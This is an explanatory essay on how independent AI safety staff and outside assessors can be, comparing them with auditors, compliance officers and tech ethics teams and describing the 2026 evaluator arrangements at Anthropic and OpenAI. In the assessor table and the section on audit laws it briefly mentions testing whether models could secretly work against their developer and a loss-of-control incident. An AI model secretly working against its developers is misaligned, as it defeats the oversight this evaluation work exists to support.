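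Most American engineers don't have a licence, because states generally exempt people who work for manufacturers. Licensing AI safety staff would also be premature, because the field doesn't yet have much settled knowledge to test. If today's leading researchers wrote the exam, they might shut out people who disagree with them, which would make an insular community more so.

### Engineers, auditors and compliance officers

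Some companies have to employ or pay people to check them. Boeing, for example, employs engineers who certify designs for the government. Their signature has legal force, and in 2020 Congress made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work, but the law didn't remove the risk of retaliation that an expert panel described. The engineers who worked on Challenger's boosters had less protection, because their managers could overrule them.

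Financial auditors are further removed from the company they check, because they work for a separate firm. But the company pays that firm, and Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron shows how this can go wrong. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Carl Bass, an expert in Andersen's own standards group, objected to some of Enron's accounting. The partners on the Enron account overruled him, and after Enron complained, Andersen removed him from Enron work. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Andersen's staff had shredded documents about the audit, and the firm collapsed after prosecutors charged it with obstruction. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

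Andersen's auditors had licences, a binding code and personal liability, and Bass did what a professional should, but this was not enough against a client worth $52 million a year. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, banned auditors from selling most consulting to companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their own auditors, however, and in 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in nearly half the audits they reviewed, although they deliberately choose many risky ones.

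An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, suggests that how auditors are paid matters a lot. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to a random group of factories, pay them a fixed fee from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. It's also much easier to recheck a pollution reading than to check whether somebody has judged a model's intentions correctly.

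Compliance officers, who make sure a company obeys the law, hold the position within a company most like that of safety staff. Paul Moore, former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, told MPs in 2009 that he had warned the board the bank was growing too fast, and that the bank dismissed him in 2004 and gave his job to a sales manager. HBOS chose its own auditor, KPMG, to investigate the dispute, and KPMG sided with the bank. HBOS needed rescuing in 2008.

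Law can strengthen such a role by punishing officers who give in to pressure and protecting those who resist it. In 2014 the US Treasury fined Thomas Haider, the former compliance chief of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, $1 million for failing to cut off outlets linked to fraud. He settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work. Other officers can cite his case when sales managers press them to give in. European Union law forbids a company from dismissing or penalising its data protection officer for doing the job, and requires the officer to report to the highest level of management. No frontier developer is known to have given its head of safety a similar guarantee.

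### Interviews with ethics staff

From about 2018, many technology companies hired people to work on the ethics of their products. Researchers have interviewed these staff in more depth than anyone has interviewed safety teams.

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd did fieldwork and interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most had formal jobs that included responsibility for ethics, and Metcalf, Moss and boyd call them "ethics owners". Companies had created these jobs because of outside criticism, but expected the staff to work within three beliefs the critics were attacking: that the industry's cleverest people know best, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards good solutions. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money but ethics can save you a lot of money".

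Metcalf and colleagues worried that a company could turn ethics into a procedure and then accept each mishap that passed the procedure, much as NASA's engineers did with damaged O-rings. They also worried that companies could copy one another's responses to public scandals but learn nothing from harm that staff elsewhere had prevented, because companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

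Four years later, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied the everyday obstacles to this work. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, four of whom worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. Many others declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly but had no authority to change a product, so they had to persuade people one at a time. Launch deadlines took priority. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and fairness was hard to measure. Reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

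Some hid what they were doing. "Kate", a pseudonym, almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. "Dave" left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, because he expected to be the one who had to blow the whistle and saw no protection if he did. Ali and colleagues concluded that companies had shifted the risk of raising problems onto individuals, and that this risk weighed most on people from marginalised backgrounds. They also asked ten product managers they knew whether their companies had a responsible AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.

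Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, examined what had led companies to take responsible AI more seriously. They interviewed 16 people at 13 companies in the summer of 2023. Every one of them mentioned fear of bad publicity, and nearly all mentioned the law. Praise had much less effect. Fear of bad publicity also led one company to keep its responsible AI work quiet so that journalists couldn't find fault with it. "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel," said another interviewee, describing the compromise many had made.

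All three samples are small and may leave out people with confidentiality agreements or bad experiences. The 2023 interviewees worked in fields such as banking, health care and entertainment, and the study doesn't identify any of their employers as a frontier developer. Wang and colleagues finished interviewing before most of the growth in frontier safety teams, and no comparable study of those teams seems to have appeared since.

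The findings about launches and reorganisations probably apply well to frontier AI developers. OpenAI compressed its testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date and closed three safety-related teams in two years. Fear of publicity is also consistent with the pauses of 2026, most of which followed incidents.

The finding about measurement applies less well to safety teams. Engineers asked ethics staff what score counted as fair and got no clear answer, whereas a safety framework is supposed to set thresholds in advance. Safety staff also have more authority on paper, better pay and leaders who talk about their subject constantly. "Kate" avoided the word "ethics", but nobody at Anthropic has to avoid the word "safety". These differences could make it easier for safety staff to say no. They could also make it harder to notice when a team only steers work and no longer refuses it, because everyone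 around the team sounds committed to safety.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had most of the advantages that safety researchers have now. They were well known, they published, and other organisations wanted to hire them.

In late 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training text. Google was building its business on such models. In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and how they had reached their decision, and said that without answers she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an angry email about how the company treated women. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate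 effect. Gebru said she hadn't resigned and Google had fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that she had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the conference deadline, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. A company can reasonably review papers that carry its name, and the criticism may have had some merit. But peer reviewers normally ask for changes to an incomplete paper, and the conference's reviewers accepted this one. Google didn't use its review to improve the paper, so it is hard to believe that quality was the whole reason.

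Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to doubt their place at the company, but he did not apologise for the decision. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of her account after she used a script to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. It dismissed her in February for moving confidential documents outside the company. As with OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026, outsiders had to judge whether the company was really acting on a breach of its information rules or using the rules as an excuse.

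Mitchell joined Hugging Face, and Gebru founded a research institute with money from foundations. Their paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the most cited in its field. Samy Bengio, the manager who had supported them, resigned in April. Google put the team under a new leader and changed some of its rules on reviewing papers and handling departures, but nobody had the power to make it reinstate either researcher. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) cites the firings as an example of the limits of corporate ethics work. Publication, a community and rival employers did save the paper and both careers. But Google lost the people most likely to object to its next model, and it could replace them.

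### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor's job doesn't depend on the company's approval. This is the main attraction of giving evaluators employee-like access, which Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026. Their companies have since made quite different arrangements.

Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, adds that METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a finding, and METR can dispute a redaction in public. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what assessors published, so the negotiations seem to have affected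 the terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company also compared the scheme to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. The comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its inspectors.

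In September, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In November, it signed up four organisations. The table compares their work with that of Anthropic's assessors, using details from NDTV and thezvi.

| Assessor | Developer | Subject | Main terms |
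|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Access much like an employee's; no company veto |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks in one report | Needs permission to publish |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Four months, two public reports |
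| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi points out that none of the four at OpenAI will check whether the company follows its own safety practices, which he considers an evaluator's main job. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. Goodfire's position is the most awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. It turned the offer down, which says something for its independence, but its work looks more like a contractor's than an inspector's.

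Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to and has to approve the models, documents and researchers that Transluce sees. The magazine isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but it quotes the assessors' own announcements. Some limits are easy to defend, since giving an outsider a copy of an unreleased model would be a security risk. Letting OpenAI choose the interviewees is harder to defend, because an assessor who wants to know why staff ignored a warning needs to talk to the people who gave it.

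OpenAI describes this as a first phase. Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with more access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and settling disputes, the sort of rules that auditors acquired only after scandals.

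### Audit and whistleblower laws

A company can withdraw outside scrutiny that it has granted voluntarily. Lawmakers have therefore taken up the issue through the transparency bill in Illinois and the independent auditing bill in California. A legal duty would stop a company from ending its audits after a bad report, but it wouldn't by itself make the auditor independent. If the developer still chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have the same conflict of interest as Andersen. The Gujarat experiment suggests that a public body should assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund.

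The state can also investigate for itself. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. He blamed a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these claims, but a lawsuit lets the state demand emails and question managers under oath, which no embedded assessor can do. One person interviewed by Wang and colleagues said that companies fear even weak lawsuits because of what might come out.

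California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers who assess or manage the most serious risks from punishment by their employer if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company has done about their report.

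This is a big improvement on Enron's time. When Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, warned the company's chairman about its accounts in 2001, the company's lawyers advised that Texas law didn't protect corporate whistleblowers.

The act still has gaps. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Ruth's pathogen result concerns a danger of that size, but she would need reasonable cause to believe the danger was specific and substantial, and one positive result in two runs may not be enough. An engineer who builds models but doesn't assess their risks may not qualify for protection at all. The act's list of people to whom staff can safely report also leaves out journalists, friends at other companies and outside assessors such as METR. A tester who took her worry to an outside assessor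 would therefore have to rely on the company's permission. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues, while OpenAI's staff have to work out which conversations the company has authorised.

### Could assessors make things worse?

Assessors could come to see things the company's way. They need its goodwill to be given access again, they may hope to work there one day, and many already know its safety staff from the same fellowships and forums. The same few organisations also work for several developers, so a company can't easily find a replacement that shares none of these ties. Cooling-off periods reduce the influence of job prospects, and a common fund would reduce the influence of money. Friendships are harder to regulate, but a team that included people from aviation or nuclear inspection would have fewer personal ties to the company's staff.

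External checks might also make employees less diligent. A tester who knows that METR will look at the model next week may check it less carefully or leave an unwelcome conclusion for METR to draw. Enron's directors told the US Senate that they had relied on assurances from Andersen, the company's auditor.

There are too few assessors to take over the work. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a person's, according to Mother Jones. Six METR staff at Anthropic will see more, but they can't repeat the work of a company with thousands of employees, so they will depend on somebody inside to tell them where to look.

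A company could keep its own staff responsible by having them record their judgement before they see the assessor's. Ruth would write down whether she thought the model was safe to release, and why, and the assessor would do the same before seeing her opinion. Both opinions would go to the board, and the assessor could publish how often they disagreed. Ruth would have a reason to be careful, because someone would compare her judgement with another expert's. If a manager pressed her to change it, the original would still be on file with an organisation he couldn't dismiss.
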